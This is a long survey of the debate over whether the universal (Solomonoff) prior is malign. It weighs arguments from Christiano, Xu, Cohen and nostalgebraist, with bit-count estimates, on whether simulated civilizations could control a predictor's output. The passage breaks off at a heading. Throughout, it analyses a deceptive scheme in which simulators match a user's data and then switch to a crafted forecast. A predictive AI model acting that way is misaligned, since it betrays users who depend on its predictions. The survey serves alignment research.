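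A more serious rival is a program with the anthropic update built in. It would search through possible worlds for important users of the prior and print what one of them sees. It would contain no agents with aims of their own, so it would never switch. Christiano replies that this program must include a description of the prior itself, and that describing even a simple programming language in its own terms takes far more bits than describing the simplest worlds. Critics answer that worlds that give rise to such a computation should be about as common as worlds that give rise to life. Both sides rely on guesses about the lengths of these descriptions, which nobody has calculated.

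### How much weight the simulators start with

Christiano measures doubts about the agents' behavior in bits. If only one civilization in a thousand tries to control the prior, the programs containing civilizations that try have a thousandth of the total weight of programs with civilizations, just as if each program were 10 bits longer. He thinks the true fraction is a good deal higher.

Reducing the simulators' lead by 10 bits eliminates it if their program is only 10 bits shorter than the plain one, but leaves them 50 bits ahead if their program is 60 bits shorter.

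A civilization can also save resources by making the attempt with a probability of only 1 percent, which lowers its weight in the prior by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. Christiano illustrates why it might accept such a loss. If simulators have 1,000 times the weight of the plain hypothesis, they hold 99.9 percent of the two hypotheses' combined weight, and halving their weight still leaves them with 99.8 percent. The trade-off is good only for simulators who are far ahead. If they had a thousandth of the plain hypothesis's weight, halving their weight would roughly halve their influence.

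For the starting weight, Christiano considers only programs that do something interesting. He finds it plausible that the simulators hold more than one part in a million, or one in a billion, of that weight, which corresponds to about 20 or 30 bits. He is guessing at these shares and does not derive them from a count of programs.

The next step is mathematical. Let q be the distribution of data streams that important users of the prior receive, with each stream weighted by its importance. Suppose the simulators manage to send streams drawn from q. Then for any other distribution ν,

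average of log₂(q(x) / ν(x)) ≥ 0, where x is drawn from q.

Averaged over important users, no distribution has a higher logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, than the simulators' own. The logarithm of their share therefore does not fall on average as data arrive. To outweigh them on average, a rival must start with more weight. If the simulators start with one part in a billion, the rival's description must be shorter than about 30 bits.

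This result covers the average important user, but our camera is one particular user. A plain hypothesis about our camera may predict every other stream badly and still beat the simulators on ours. In the debate, Christiano says what matters is the logarithm of the number of predictions the simulators want to influence. If they start with a billionth of the prior and divide their effort equally among 2¹⁰⁰ streams, their combined weight on ours is about 2⁻¹³⁰, which is enough to beat a plain program of 140 bits but not one of 120.

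According to one guess from the debate, the laws of physics take only a few hundred bits, but the whole plain program probably takes more than 10,000, because it has to specify the outcomes of a great many quantum events as well as the pointer. The simulators' program also has to match those outcomes, which could add as many bits to it. If each outcome produces a different stream, the number of streams the simulators might want to influence is far larger than 2¹⁰⁰. We can therefore infer little about the real odds from the gap between 10,000 bits and 130.

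### Sixteen bytes against a million

Xu first explains why the shortest program might work indirectly, by simulating another world. He invents a programming language, python^10, that works like Python except that the programmer must type every letter and digit outside quotation marks ten times in a row. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. For almost any task, the shortest python^10 program is therefore exec, with each letter repeated ten times, followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation marks.

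Ignoring punctuation, a program with 1,000 letters takes 10,000 in the tenfold spelling and 1,040 using exec. If python^10 had some safety feature that Python lacks, almost none of its shortest programs would have that feature. In the analogy, the simulators' world corresponds to exec. But the detour shortens a program only if it saves more than it adds. Exec obviously does, but it is disputed whether a detour through another world would.

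Xu then estimates the length of a program that computes a world with simulators, using Conway's Game of Life.

| Part of the program | Bytes | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | 6 | Shortest of four programs that people have written, of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes |
| Starting pattern | 8 | A guess that some pattern of 8 by 8 cells leads to intelligent life |
| Which cell to read, and how often | 2 | A guess |
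| Total | 16 | Xu's range is 10 to 1,000 |

Xu uses the 6-byte program because simulators would concentrate on users whose machine gives their world a short description. He notes that a starting pattern can grow forever with only 10 cells. In HighLife, a variant of the game, a pattern can copy itself with only 12. Intelligence would require much more than growth and copying. A square of 64 cells has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns, and no one knows whether any of them leads to intelligent life.

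Xu compares this total with the information the user has already observed by the time of an important decision. These observations imply that someone is using the universal prior, on a particular machine, for a decision that matters. He guesses that they contain at least a million bytes of raw information, though he admits to "some cart-horse issues" with this figure. Programs that fit the observations would then be at least a million bytes long. A world with agents takes only 10 to 1,000 of those bytes, which leaves nearly a million for choosing a world whose inhabitants want to influence this particular decision.

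The comparison does not show that the simulation hypothesis is more probable. A million bytes of observations may have a much shorter description, because laws of nature determine much of what a camera records. Even if the shortest description did take a million bytes, the plain program could include it too. The odds depend on the difference between the two programs' lengths. With both programs about a million bytes long, the simulation hypothesis would still be about 3 × 10³⁸ times less probable if its program were sixteen bytes (128 bits) longer overall.

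Xu's figures for the savings are also guesses. He supposes that the simulators' world is simple for only one user in a million to one in a billion, which saves 20 to 30 bits, and that one decision in a thousand is important, which saves another 10. The total is at most 40 bits, which is less than the 80 bits at the low end of his range for the simulators' world.

His figures leave out a larger saving. He compares important decisions only with other decisions, but a plain program must also distinguish a decision-maker's sensor from every star and dust cloud. The simulators outweigh the plain program only if this difference saves them the missing 40 bits, or about 90 bits if their world takes 16 bytes to describe.

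Xu describes the argument as closer to an existence claim than a claim about simulators in general. Most civilizations might be too complicated to specify or have no interest in us. The prior would still be malign if one civilization wanted to influence our universe and had a program simpler than any other that predicts equally well.

### Whether turning malign takes extra bits

A program that predicts a million bits correctly and then deceives its user seems to need everything an honest predictor needs, plus an instruction to begin deceiving. If so, an honest program would always be shorter. Hutter's rival model, which behaves differently from a chosen year on, does need extra instructions to specify that change.

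Christiano and Xu reply that the simulators' program contains no such instruction. It might only run a certain grid of cells and print the value at one location every so many steps. The inhabitants, who arise from the rules of the grid, decide on the deception themselves. Christiano compares the objection to an argument that a program for the whole universe must be longer than a program for the Earth in 1997, since computing the universe includes computing the Earth in 1997. That argument fails because the program for a whole universe can be shorter than the program for one part of it.

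This rebuts the claim that a switch always takes extra bits, but it does not settle whether the simulators' program is shorter than the plain one. It also gives deceivers no advantage over simulators who copy the data faithfully forever. How the weight divides between these two groups depends mainly on what civilizations want. If faithful simulators held nine tenths of the simulators' weight, at most a tenth could ever go to a crafted forecast.

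Another form of the objection is that an agent must know a stream so far to deceive a user about how it continues, so the program needs all the information in the true stream as well as a description of the agent. Christiano answers that the program need not specify the stream, because the agent arises on its own and picks at random from the streams it would like to influence. This takes fewer bits than describing the stream directly if such streams are rare enough.

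The critic doubted that both conditions could hold, arguing that if predicting a stream is unusually important, there should be a simple reason why, and that reason should provide a short description of the stream with no agent in it. Christiano replied that a robot's camera is more important than other places on Earth but no simpler. He agreed that the outcome depends on how many bits it takes to pick out the important streams.

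### Whether rival simulators cancel out

If many civilizations with different aims try to steer the same decision, their efforts might cancel out. They could foresee this and decide not to try. Xu replies that the rivals are unlikely to be equally strong. A civilization whose program is 10 bits shorter than a rival's has 1,024 times as much influence. Civilizations with different values also care about different decisions, so a given decision might attract only a few strong competitors.

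Even equal rivals could take turns. In Xu's example, 100 civilizations with the same influence each act with 1 percent probability, so each expects a hundredth of the gains. If each decides independently, exactly one acts in about 37 percent of cases, none acts in another 37 percent, and two or more act at once in the rest. They would need to coordinate to ensure that exactly one acts each time.

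Christiano expects agents inside simple programs to steer the universal prior through acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate reach an agreement by each working out what the others would accept. He says his confidence in this is a minority view. A skeptic asked for a model of many possible worlds in which such trade is rational, and suggested that most would-be traders might be dealing with partners who don't exist.

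But cancellation would not make the forecast accurate. Suppose the plain hypothesis assigns a probability of 100 percent to the next bit being a 1, and simulators hold 99 percent of the weight. If half of that weight is on a 0 and half on a 1, the overall probability of a 1 is 50.5 percent. No civilization controls the forecast, but the user loses almost all the information that the plain hypothesis provides. The prior remains reliable only if the rivals never try to influence it because they expect to cancel each other out.

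### Whether manipulation stops paying

To influence the prior, simulators have to use computing power to search many worlds for users of the prior and to study their own world for possible output channels. In return they get a small influence over someone else's beliefs, and they share that influence with many competitors. They might prefer to use their resources for something they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

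Christiano replies that competition can't prevent the prior from becoming malign. As long as few civilizations manipulate it, each newcomer gains a lot of influence. This gain becomes small only when manipulators already hold a large majority of the weight, which means the prior is already malign.

The resources needed to influence the decision limit how many civilizations try. Suppose, as an invented example, that the plain hypothesis has a weight of 1,000 and each competing civilization has a weight of 1. Complete control of the decision is worth V to each civilization, and each receives a fraction of V equal to its share of the total weight. Each attempt uses resources worth c. If n civilizations take part, each receives V / (1,000 + n), so more join until this falls to c.

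| V divided by c | Civilizations that join | Their share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or less | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |

Christiano's reply to the objection holds in the last row, where control is worth a million times the resources an attempt uses. In the first row, no one manipulates the prior because even the first newcomer would lose by trying. His reply therefore depends on an attempt using few resources relative to the value of control.

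Christiano argues that simulators can work out a user's data once and send them through many channels. Xu adds that a large civilization can simulate small worlds easily and can spread the computing work over many users. Simulators would need the most computation for a user whose data depend on exact historical detail, because matching those data would take a very precise simulation. Christiano admits that this could make the prior harmless after it is updated on real data. He thinks it probably would not, because civilizations in very large worlds could run such simulations and some would take an interest in small worlds.

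The value of controlling the prior also depends on how many people use it. Xu considers a case in which civilizations everywhere conclude that the prior is malign and stop basing decisions on it, so nobody has a reason to manipulate it. He notes that the incentive would remain if some civilization didn't recognize the danger, or had so much computing power that it began basing decisions on a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone there discovered it. Even without such a civilization, the outcome might not last, since a prior that nobody manipulates would be safe to use again, and using it would restore the incentive to manipulate it.

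## Whether those agents could control what their program outputs

Simulators can influence a forecast only through the bits their program outputs. Michael Cohen replied to Christiano that agents inside a program could know almost nothing about those bits, and concluded that simulators do not make up most of the universal prior. Christiano defended his argument in the comments, and their exchange ended with estimates in bits.

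### A tape that nobody inside can read

Cohen describes a Turing machine with three types of tape. The input tape supplies random bits, which the machine reads once and in order. The machine computes the simulators' world on several work tapes, where it can read, write and move in both directions. It writes its predictions on the output tape from left to right and never reads them back. For every combination of the machine's internal state and the symbols it is reading, a table of instructions specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

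Cohen's version of the prior is a mixture of all machines of this type. The machines with n states equally share a total weight of 6/(π²n²), so one-state machines together get 61 percent of the weight and ten-state machines get 0.6 percent. There are also far more ten-state machines than one-state machines, so each one gets a minute share. A world with simple laws therefore has an advantage in this version too.

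The simulators could discover the instructions for the work tapes, because those are their laws of physics, but the output instructions have no effect inside their world. If every "write 1" became a "write 0", the prediction would be reversed, but the simulators' history would stay the same. Even if one of the work tapes held a perfect copy of the output, the simulators would have no way of knowing it was a copy.

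In 2016 Christiano allowed a few extra bits for signaling the output channel to the inhabitants. Cohen objects that only the table of instructions could carry such a signal, so someone would have to laboriously design a world whose inhabitants believed the right thing about the output without any evidence. Christiano agrees that this would be impractical and says the simulators would have to guess.

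The only evidence Cohen allows the agents is their own existence. If people somewhere run many machines and stop each one when it makes a wrong prediction, a machine that is still running has probably matched some data stream in those people's world. Cohen thinks our universe has no output tape, in which case our existence is no evidence about one.

### 127 bits of ignorance

Cohen illustrates the difficulty with a machine that has ten states, two work tapes and one input tape, all using only zeros and ones. The three tapes can show 2³ = 8 combinations of symbols, so with ten states there are 80 situations, each with its own output instruction. Each instruction has three options: write a 0 and move on, write a 1 and move on, or do nothing. The simulators therefore face

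3⁸⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10³⁸ possible output rules, and log₂ 3⁸⁰ ≈ 127 bits.

Cohen assumes that the agents know everything else about the machine and that all these rules are equally probable. Even if they found that state 7 organizes everything important in their world, state 7 would be no more likely to write the output. Any rule they guess has a probability of 3⁻⁸⁰ of being the true one, however intelligent they are, because they have no evidence about which rule is true.

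Christiano accepts this bound but denies that it refutes his argument. He argues that the plain hypothesis also needs an output rule, one that happens to read a particular camera. None of the 3⁸⁰ rules in the example does that. A camera's data might be stored on a hard drive as patterns of magnetization, and the drive moves through space at high speed. A machine would need many additional states to locate the drive, follow it and decode the patterns. Cohen accepts that the comparison has to include rules with additional states, and that some rules need fewer of them than others.

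The 127 bits measure how rarely the simulators' guess matches the actual rule, and they also should not be counted twice against the simulators. The prior includes every machine, so it includes the rare ones where the guess matches. The simulators' ignorance is a disadvantage only if their guesses match the actual rule less often than the plain hypothesis's rule occurs.

### What simulators would have to change

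Christiano originally suggested that simulators could use the simplest places in their world as channels and leave the rest alone. In a grid that starts with a single live cell, for example, they might control that cell's location. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives other examples of simple channels, such as whether a certain pattern appears in a certain region, or whether the total number of cells is odd or even. But a channel with a short description can still be hard to control. Simulators could not choose whether the total is odd or even without knowing the state of every cell.

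Cohen thinks a simple place is the worst one for the simulators to choose. Their efforts matter most if their machine has a large share of the weight after the user has observed some data, and in that case it is probably among the simplest machines that print those data. If the data came from a simple part of the simulators' world, a much simpler machine could probably print them without computing the rest of that world. The simulators should therefore expect the output to depend on the most complex features of their world, and altering those would disrupt things that they and others value.

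If one inhabitant in a thousand cares about the universal prior, Christiano counts this as a loss of about 10 bits. Cohen replies that this minority could not work undisturbed in a remote place, and that the majority would not let it reshape their society. In the minority's position, the best plan he can think of is to make his own world develop as he would like observers to believe theirs will, for instance by rewarding virtue so that they expect it to be rewarded in their world too, but he thinks even this is unlikely to work.

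The switch could also end the simulators' own world. If someone stops the simulation at its first wrong prediction, the simulators get only one chance to mislead a stranger. Cohen expects a party that wants to keep the simulation going to have far more supporters than one that wants to end it at the right moment. The first party's policy would also be easy to follow, because the output has apparently matched the data so far and everyone would only need to carry on as before.

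Christiano describes a different situation, in which the user reasons about the prior and nobody runs the machines, so a wrong prediction doesn't stop anything. His simulators also exist in infinitely many machines rather than one, all containing the same world and differing only in their output rules. The simulators want some of those machines to print the user's data followed by a crafted bit, and they lose nothing in the others.

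The simulators also concentrate on rules that have not printed anything yet. Cohen expects most simple machines to start printing long before life evolves, because a machine that waited for life would need a cumbersome description of what to wait for. Christiano answers that a rule that reads a camera must also print nothing until someone builds the camera. He suggests rules that begin after a long delay, or that respond only to an event that has never occurred naturally, which the simulators could then cause.

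### The camera and the other channels

Christiano keeps the physics fixed and considers all the ways of adding an output rule to it. He supposes, choosing the figure arbitrarily, that a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of these rules read one particular camera on Earth. Perhaps 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ of them read the most energetic events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control. Both fractions are tiny, but the second is 2⁴⁰⁰ times the first.

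The people who built the camera knew nothing about the machine underneath their physics and were not trying to communicate with it. The simulators are trying, and they can pursue several plans at once:

- They can run physics experiments of unprecedented energy and encode the data in the results.
- They can arrange matter in clumps the size of stars, or send the data out to infinity as radiation.
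- They can build a quadrillion cameras that all record the same stream.

The agents never learn whether their attempts to control the output work. In the Game of Life, they could, with great effort, make a single cell display the data at successive steps, because a rule for reading one cell is much shorter than a rule for finding and decoding a moving hard drive. They could also use the small region that contained the first live cells. Christiano claims that more rules read that region than any given distant one, because the fraction of rules reading a given place must fall toward zero with distance.

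Most output rules are beyond the simulators' control, but Christiano thinks they can ignore those. He sees only two real disadvantages for them. They live later in history than the camera, and their world contains more interesting structures that a rule might choose. He considers both effects small but has no calculation to show it. He tentatively expects the simulators to have an overwhelming advantage if they devote a larger share of their universe, for a larger part of its history, to sending data than the user's universe devotes to cameras.

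In a separate discussion, Christiano said that an awkward output channel is as much of a problem for the plain hypothesis as for simulators. Another critic agreed but said that Christiano's argument seemed to need some asymmetry between the two. Christiano replied that simulators can choose the least awkward channel, whereas a camera is wherever its builders happened to put it. He had thought less about programs that also receive inputs, such as a record of the user's actions, but would be surprised if they changed the result.

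### Sending the data backwards

Cohen tried to find a simpler case on which they disagreed. Suppose the simulators only want the next output bit to be a 1. For every machine that would print a 1, there is an equally probable machine that would print a 0, since swapping the two symbols in the output instructions turns one machine into the other. Cohen asked whether all the simulators' actions would then be equally good.

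Christiano said that simulators who guess wrongly how their output will be read would not produce the opposite of the forecast they want, because they know the data the user has already seen. Suppose the data are 01011 and the simulators want the user to expect a 1 next. They send 010111, using light of one frequency for each 1 and another for each 0. If the rule reads the frequencies the other way round, the machine prints 101000. This doesn't match the user's first bit, so the machine drops out of the forecast instead of predicting a 0.

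The symmetry halves the fraction of rules under which the plan works, but according to Christiano, it also halves the fraction that read the camera correctly, so the odds stay the same. He concedes that without any data to match, the simulators could not make the first bit more likely to be a 1.

Cohen then partly withdrew his claim of total ignorance. The simulators can expect the output to have a short description given their world, so if they write a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere in their world, the output becomes slightly more likely to contain that string or some simple variation of it. Cohen still thinks this gives them extremely limited and imprecise control.

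### Acting on a guess that is almost certainly wrong

Any fixed way of listing the output rules determines what fraction of them read a camera and what fraction read something that simulators can control, but nobody has worked out these fractions. Cohen and Christiano also disagree about whether sensible agents would act on a guess that is almost certain to fail, and knowing the fractions would not be enough to settle that.

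Christiano converts each doubt about what agents would do into a loss of bits. Cohen thinks this replaces the agents' judgment with coin tosses. He imagines a choice between a certain reward of 0.9 and a gamble that yields 1 or 0 with equal probability. A sensible agent takes the 0.9 every time. It doesn't toss a coin and, on heads, act as though the gamble were sure to yield 1. Similarly, an agent that gives 1 percent of its concern to influencing the prior might never pursue that aim. It doesn't have a 1 percent chance of devoting itself entirely to it.

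How Christiano's simulators choose a channel raises the same problem. He first proposed that when channels conflict, the simulators could pick one at random in proportion to its probability. If three quarters of the relevant rules read channel A and one quarter read channel B, this method succeeds 62.5 percent of the time, while always choosing A succeeds 75 percent of the time. Christiano agreed that simulators who understood their situation well would do better by concentrating on the best set of channels.

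He continued to defend randomizing as a way to save resources, though acting with a probability of 1 percent loses about 7 bits. Cohen compares this to wanting a pair of shoes that costs $100, which is more than he will pay. He could buy them with a probability of 1 percent, for an expected $1, but he would then get them only one time in a hundred.

Christiano answers that influence is not proportional to weight, so simulators with a large lead can afford the loss:

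| Simulators' weight relative to the plain hypothesis | Share if they always act | Share if they act with probability 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 91% |
| Equal | 50% | 1% |

In the first row, the simulators keep most of their influence while using a hundredth of the expected resources, whereas in the second they lose nearly all of it, much as Cohen's comparison implies. The first row also requires the user's beliefs to reflect the simulators' policy, for example because they committed to it early or because the user can predict it. Christiano adds that if simulators lead by X bits, a critic has to argue that they would not try even in a fraction 2^(−X) of worlds. That would be an extraordinarily strong claim about how agents behave if the lead were 400 bits, but with a lead of 10 bits the critic would only have to argue that fewer than one civilization in a thousand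 would try.

### Where the exchange stopped

Cohen also objected to the comparison of channels, because simulators who control a channel must still choose what to send, and our camera is only one of many streams they might copy. On Christiano's figures, if they divide a channel with a share of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ equally among 2⁴⁰⁰ streams, each stream gets 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the same share the camera gets from the rules that read it directly.

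The anthropic update, the saving from copying only important users of the prior, reduces the number of streams. But Cohen argues that the rival program with the anthropic update built in makes the same selection without any simulators. He compares the lengths of the two programs:

Simulators: successful control of the output + the camera − the saving from the anthropic update

Direct program: instructions for the anthropic update + the camera − the saving from the anthropic update

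The terms for the camera and the saving are the same in both lines, so they cancel. The comparison then depends only on whether getting simulators who control their output takes fewer bits than writing the instructions for the search directly.

Christiano objected to subtracting one enormous number from another. He thought the logarithm of the number of targets was enough, and he considered it fairly small. Cohen replied that simulators could choose fewer targets, but would then probably miss us. If they chose so few that they lost 7 bits less than the camera's length after the saving, there would be a 99 percent chance that they had left out our camera. If different simulators chose different targets, about 1 percent of them would choose us, and counting only those simulators would add the 7 bits back.

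They agreed that the result would be close to all or nothing. Simulators can steer every important prediction if controlled channels outweigh the direct search, but they can take over a few predictions at most if the direct search is ahead by more than a few bits.

Cohen then gave rough estimates, each with a range. He was 50 percent confident that each estimate would fall within its range if he spent another hour on it.

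| What the program needs | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The machine has not printed anything yet | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important users' data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to make a switch | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for simulators | 96 | |
| Direct program without simulators | 30 | 18–100 |

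On these estimates the direct program is 66 bits shorter, which favors it by about 7 × 10¹⁹ to 1. But the ranges are wide enough to allow the opposite result, since the low ends for the simulators add up to 47 bits, less than half the high end for the direct program, although Cohen expected the errors to be correlated.

The fourth and fifth rows together imply that only about one civilization in a million both copies the data and makes a switch. Christiano found this surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible." Cohen's 5 bits for the switch mean that 31 out of 32 civilizations that try to influence their output do so because they hope to survive.

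Christiano thought that the first three rows described the simulators' program inefficiently. A shorter program might search many worlds for a beacon, a conspicuous pattern that agents could build to influence the prior. He found it extremely likely that a beacon would be easier to specify than an important decision. Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits and lowered his third estimate from 40 to 25. Cohen added that the program would also have to choose among several beacons and convert the chosen one into bits. He tentatively guessed that the searches for beacons and for important decisions differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

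Suppose the search for beacons takes 15 bits instead of the 30 needed to search for decisions. If the simulators' two decisions still add 20 bits, their program takes 35 bits and the direct program leads by 32 to 1. But Christiano also argued that looking for a deliberately built beacon would remove most of the bits in the fourth row, because the search would find only civilizations that had already decided to send something. If it removed all 15 of those bits, the simulators' program would take 20 bits and lead by 1,024 to 1. The exchange stopped before either of them showed how long any of these searches would be.

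## Whether a computable world can predict someone who uses an uncomputable prior

To manipulate someone who uses the universal prior, simulators have to know which decision that person faces and which forecast would push it their way, as well as control their own output. In August 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that simulators cannot find out the decision or the forecast, because they live inside a program and the universal prior is uncomputable.

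No program can calculate the exact prior, so nobody inside a program can simulate a person who uses it. Christiano's simulators search worlds for people who use the prior, but they could run only the computable ones, where people would have only a computable imitation of it. Any people who consult the exact prior might exist in an uncomputable world, beyond what the simulators could run.

The simulators' output always counts toward the exact prior, because their program is one term in the sum. It might not count toward the imitation, which might never run their program or stop it before life evolves. So, according to nostalgebraist, simulators can influence the exact prior without being able to work out how to use that influence. They can study people who use the imitation, but it is unclear how they could influence those people.

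One commenter suggested that people could still use the prior by approximating it from below, but nostalgebraist replied that they could never tell how close they were. A program with access to random bits can draw samples from the prior, but the commenter agreed that these samples do not give the conditional probabilities needed for a forecast. Another commenter guessed that some fairly simple worlds have just enough uncomputable physics for their inhabitants to look up shortest descriptions. Simulators in a computable world could not run those worlds, though they might reason about them.

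### Why a simulation of oneself runs late

Suppose the simulators instead simulate people who use a computable approximation of the prior. They can influence the approximation only if the programs it runs include their own. A full simulation of such a user therefore contains the user's world, the user's calculation and, within that calculation, the simulators' own world again. Each level also contains irrelevant galaxies and programs, which take time to compute.

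Suppose, with invented figures, that life appears in the simulators' world at step 10¹², the user reads the output at step 10¹³, and the simulators need 1,000 steps of their own time to advance the inner copy of their world by one step. They then need 10¹⁶ steps to run the copy to the moment of reading. By then their own world is long past step 10¹³, so they learn what the user read too late to change it. If the user reads the output ten times later, the delay is about ten times longer, so waiting does not help.

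nostalgebraist allows that the simulators might skip ahead by inferring what the user will do. This could help them find an output channel, since a channel that the user's procedure has read once will probably be read again. Choosing the message is harder. They would have to forecast events in the user's world beyond the point their simulation had reached, probably over an extremely long period.

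### Why a useful imitation might ignore slow worlds

The simulators expect people to adopt an imitation of the uncomputable prior because it is useful. A useful procedure has to return an answer in finite time, so it must drop programs that run too long. Its designers might also give faster programs more weight among those that finish, as the speed prior does. Then, if time ran short, they would mostly drop programs with little weight.

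A program that computes a universe until life evolves, and then computes other universes inside it, is short but extremely slow. The universal prior does not penalize slowness, but a practical imitation probably would. nostalgebraist concludes that the imitation's errors consistently give programs like the simulators' too little weight, rather than varying randomly around the exact prior.

A commenter who defended Christiano's argument denied that every good method of prediction favors fast computation and gave the theories of physics as a counterexample. A comment under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes an imitation of the universal prior that gives equal weight to all programs of some fixed length and runs each for at most a fixed number of steps. A slow world that fits within this time limit loses no weight for being slow. According to the comment, this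 version keeps analogs of the universal prior's main properties, including a bound on how much worse it can do than any efficient predictor with a short description.

The simulators would still have far less computing power than the user. If the programs have N bits and each may run for T steps, running them all takes up to 2^N × T steps, while a world inside one of them lasts at most T steps. With N = 1,000, the user's calculation can be about 10³⁰¹ times as long as the history of any world it contains. Nobody in those worlds could repeat the calculation step by step, so the simulators would need a faster way to predict its result.

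The result also depends on who uses the prior. One commenter argued that any approximation we could build would give simulators no weight, because we could never run their programs for long enough, whereas someone in a world with vastly more computing power could. Another commenter called nostalgebraist's objection basically correct, but preferred to say that "the hypothetical is confused" rather than that the argument is wrong. On this view, whether an uncomputable prior is malign depends on how the user gets access to it, what kind of approximation they have, and how much anyone else cares about decisions made in that situation.

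### Understanding a user without running a copy

nostalgebraist traces both difficulties to a more general one. Someone who is one candidate among many in a search, and who understands the whole search well enough to steer it, seems capable enough to replace it. Christiano's argument therefore needs a gap between the ability to use the prior and the lesser ability to understand its users well enough to control them.

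The defender of the argument thought such gaps were common, since most problems can be solved by both fast and slow methods. Suppose a government recruits ten experts to advise it on a decision. One of them can guess which signals the government will use to decide whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak, and can use these guesses to gain influence. The expert can do this without building a second government and hiring ten cloned experts.

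Another commenter objected that the other nine experts can make similar guesses, so predicting the outcome requires reasoning about all ten at once. The defender answered that the experts are then playing a game in which everyone moves at the same time, and that some people are better at such games even though each player has to think about what the rest are thinking.

Another example, proposed by a commenter, avoids the regress. Several people must find the volume of a pyramid, and each receives different measurements. A participant who knows geometry and knows which measurements the others have can work out who can find the exact volume and who can only set limits on it. If everyone is perfectly skilled at geometry, the participant does not have to model anyone's thoughts. The commenter suggested that simulators might likewise reason about which civilizations are common and what they would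 do, but called this extension speculative.

This kind of general reasoning can weaken the influence it is supposed to explain. If a user asks only how civilizations usually behave, a single civilization gains nothing by behaving differently, because, as nostalgebraist points out, the user never looks at it individually. Simulators who want to affect a particular forecast need a user whose model is detailed enough to reflect their choice.

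They could also leave a message without modeling its readers. One commenter imagines that a very short program computes our universe and that the universe's center is close enough to reach by rocket. We put up a plaque there saying that the answer to every question is SpongeBob. Anyone elsewhere who runs the program to see what is at the center finds the plaque. But people who know nothing about their readers cannot fit the message to a reader's decision. The commenter who described the approximation from below similarly saw no clear way to manipulate anyone precisely through the prior, but could imagine a civilization making its moral standards conspicuous in case someone sympathetic was simulating it.

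### Whether a small error stays small

The defender proposed assuming that the simulators approximate the prior well, treating their approximation as exact, and correcting for the differences afterwards, as theorists often do with idealized problems. nostalgebraist replied that setting a small quantity to zero usually changes the answer only slightly, but in singular perturbation problems it makes the answer qualitatively wrong. For example, a very thin layer of air next to an airplane's wing moves differently from the rest, and anyone who leaves it out will make large mistakes about how the air affects the wing.

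The prior might be such a case because it refers to itself. If the simulators had the exact prior, they would be consulting the same prior that contained them, and a single consistent description would cover both. If they have only an approximation, it contains cruder versions of the simulators, who consult a cruder approximation, and so on. What happens at each level depends on the level below. nostalgebraist did not know whether this series converges or what it would converge to.

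How much an error at a lower level affects the top level depends on whether it shrinks or grows on the way up. In one hypothetical case, each level passes on half of the error from the level below, so a completely wrong model ten levels down changes the top level by less than 0.1 percent. In another, each level doubles the error, so an error of one part in a million grows to about 100 percent after twenty levels.

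The defender called this the crux and agreed that the argument would fail if the prior were definitely a singular case, but thought it probably was not. Some chess programs choose a move by searching through the opponent's replies, their own replies to those, and so on. They can play quite well even if they treat all moves beyond a certain depth as random. Similar methods usually find the equilibrium of games in which both players move at once, where each player's reasoning about the other has no last level.

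In these examples, crude assumptions about the deeper levels do little harm at the top level. The simulators' choice of message may be more sensitive to error. If sending a 0 seems only slightly better for them than sending a 1, a small error in their model of the user can reverse their choice and make them push the forecast in the wrong direction.

nostalgebraist also objected that the error cannot be made as small as one likes, because no single program approximates the universal prior arbitrarily well. The defender believed this was true but said that the argument did not need it. A computable prior over a finite set of programs that always finish could still include worlds with clever agents.

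### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

The defender also proposed making the self-reference exact. But a program that could look up its own future output could then do the opposite. Suppose it looks up whether it will print a 1, then prints a different symbol if the answer is "yes" and a 1 if the answer is "no". Either answer would be false.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction with an oracle that answers some questions at random. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not calculate itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question is whether, given the bits so far, a particular program's probability of printing a 1 next is greater than some number p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no"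 if it is less, and may answer at random only if the two are equal.

A contrary program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of printing a 1 is greater than one half, then print a 0 if the answer is "yes" and a 1 if it is "no". The oracle can answer "yes" half the time. The program then prints a 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which equals the threshold in its question, so the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Fallenstein and Taylor show that agents who reason with such an oracle play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also gives all the players access to one reflective oracle, which lets them reason consistently about one another's strategies without an infinite regress.

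A critic in the discussion replied that a consistent forecast may contain no useful information. The forecast for the contrary program is only that its two possible outputs are equally likely, and the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is to play each option a third of the time. The critic expected the simulators' message to be essentially random bits if it depends on a forecast that in turn depends on the message.

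The defender answered that other games have more informative equilibria. If only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions are consistent with everyone's reasoning, knowing this provides 99 of the 100 bits needed to identify the action. The critic agreed that an equilibrium can narrow down what players will do even when their choices depend on each other. But if a program does whatever the oracle predicts, many predictions can be self-fulfilling, and the definition doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. For example, suppose a program prints a 1 if the oracle answers "yes" to the question above, and a 0 otherwise. Its probability of printing a 1 could consistently be 0, one half or 1.

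Christiano's simulators seem closer to this obliging program than to the contrary one. They print a 0 to make the forecast favor a 0, and printing it does raise the probability of a 0, so no contradiction forces them to act at random. They could still have reason to act at random if rival simulators gained by surprising one another, for instance over which users to target. Both commenters wanted a formal model, and the critic expected any model in which messages got through to need "heroic assumptions".

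### Predictors that belong to their own hypotheses

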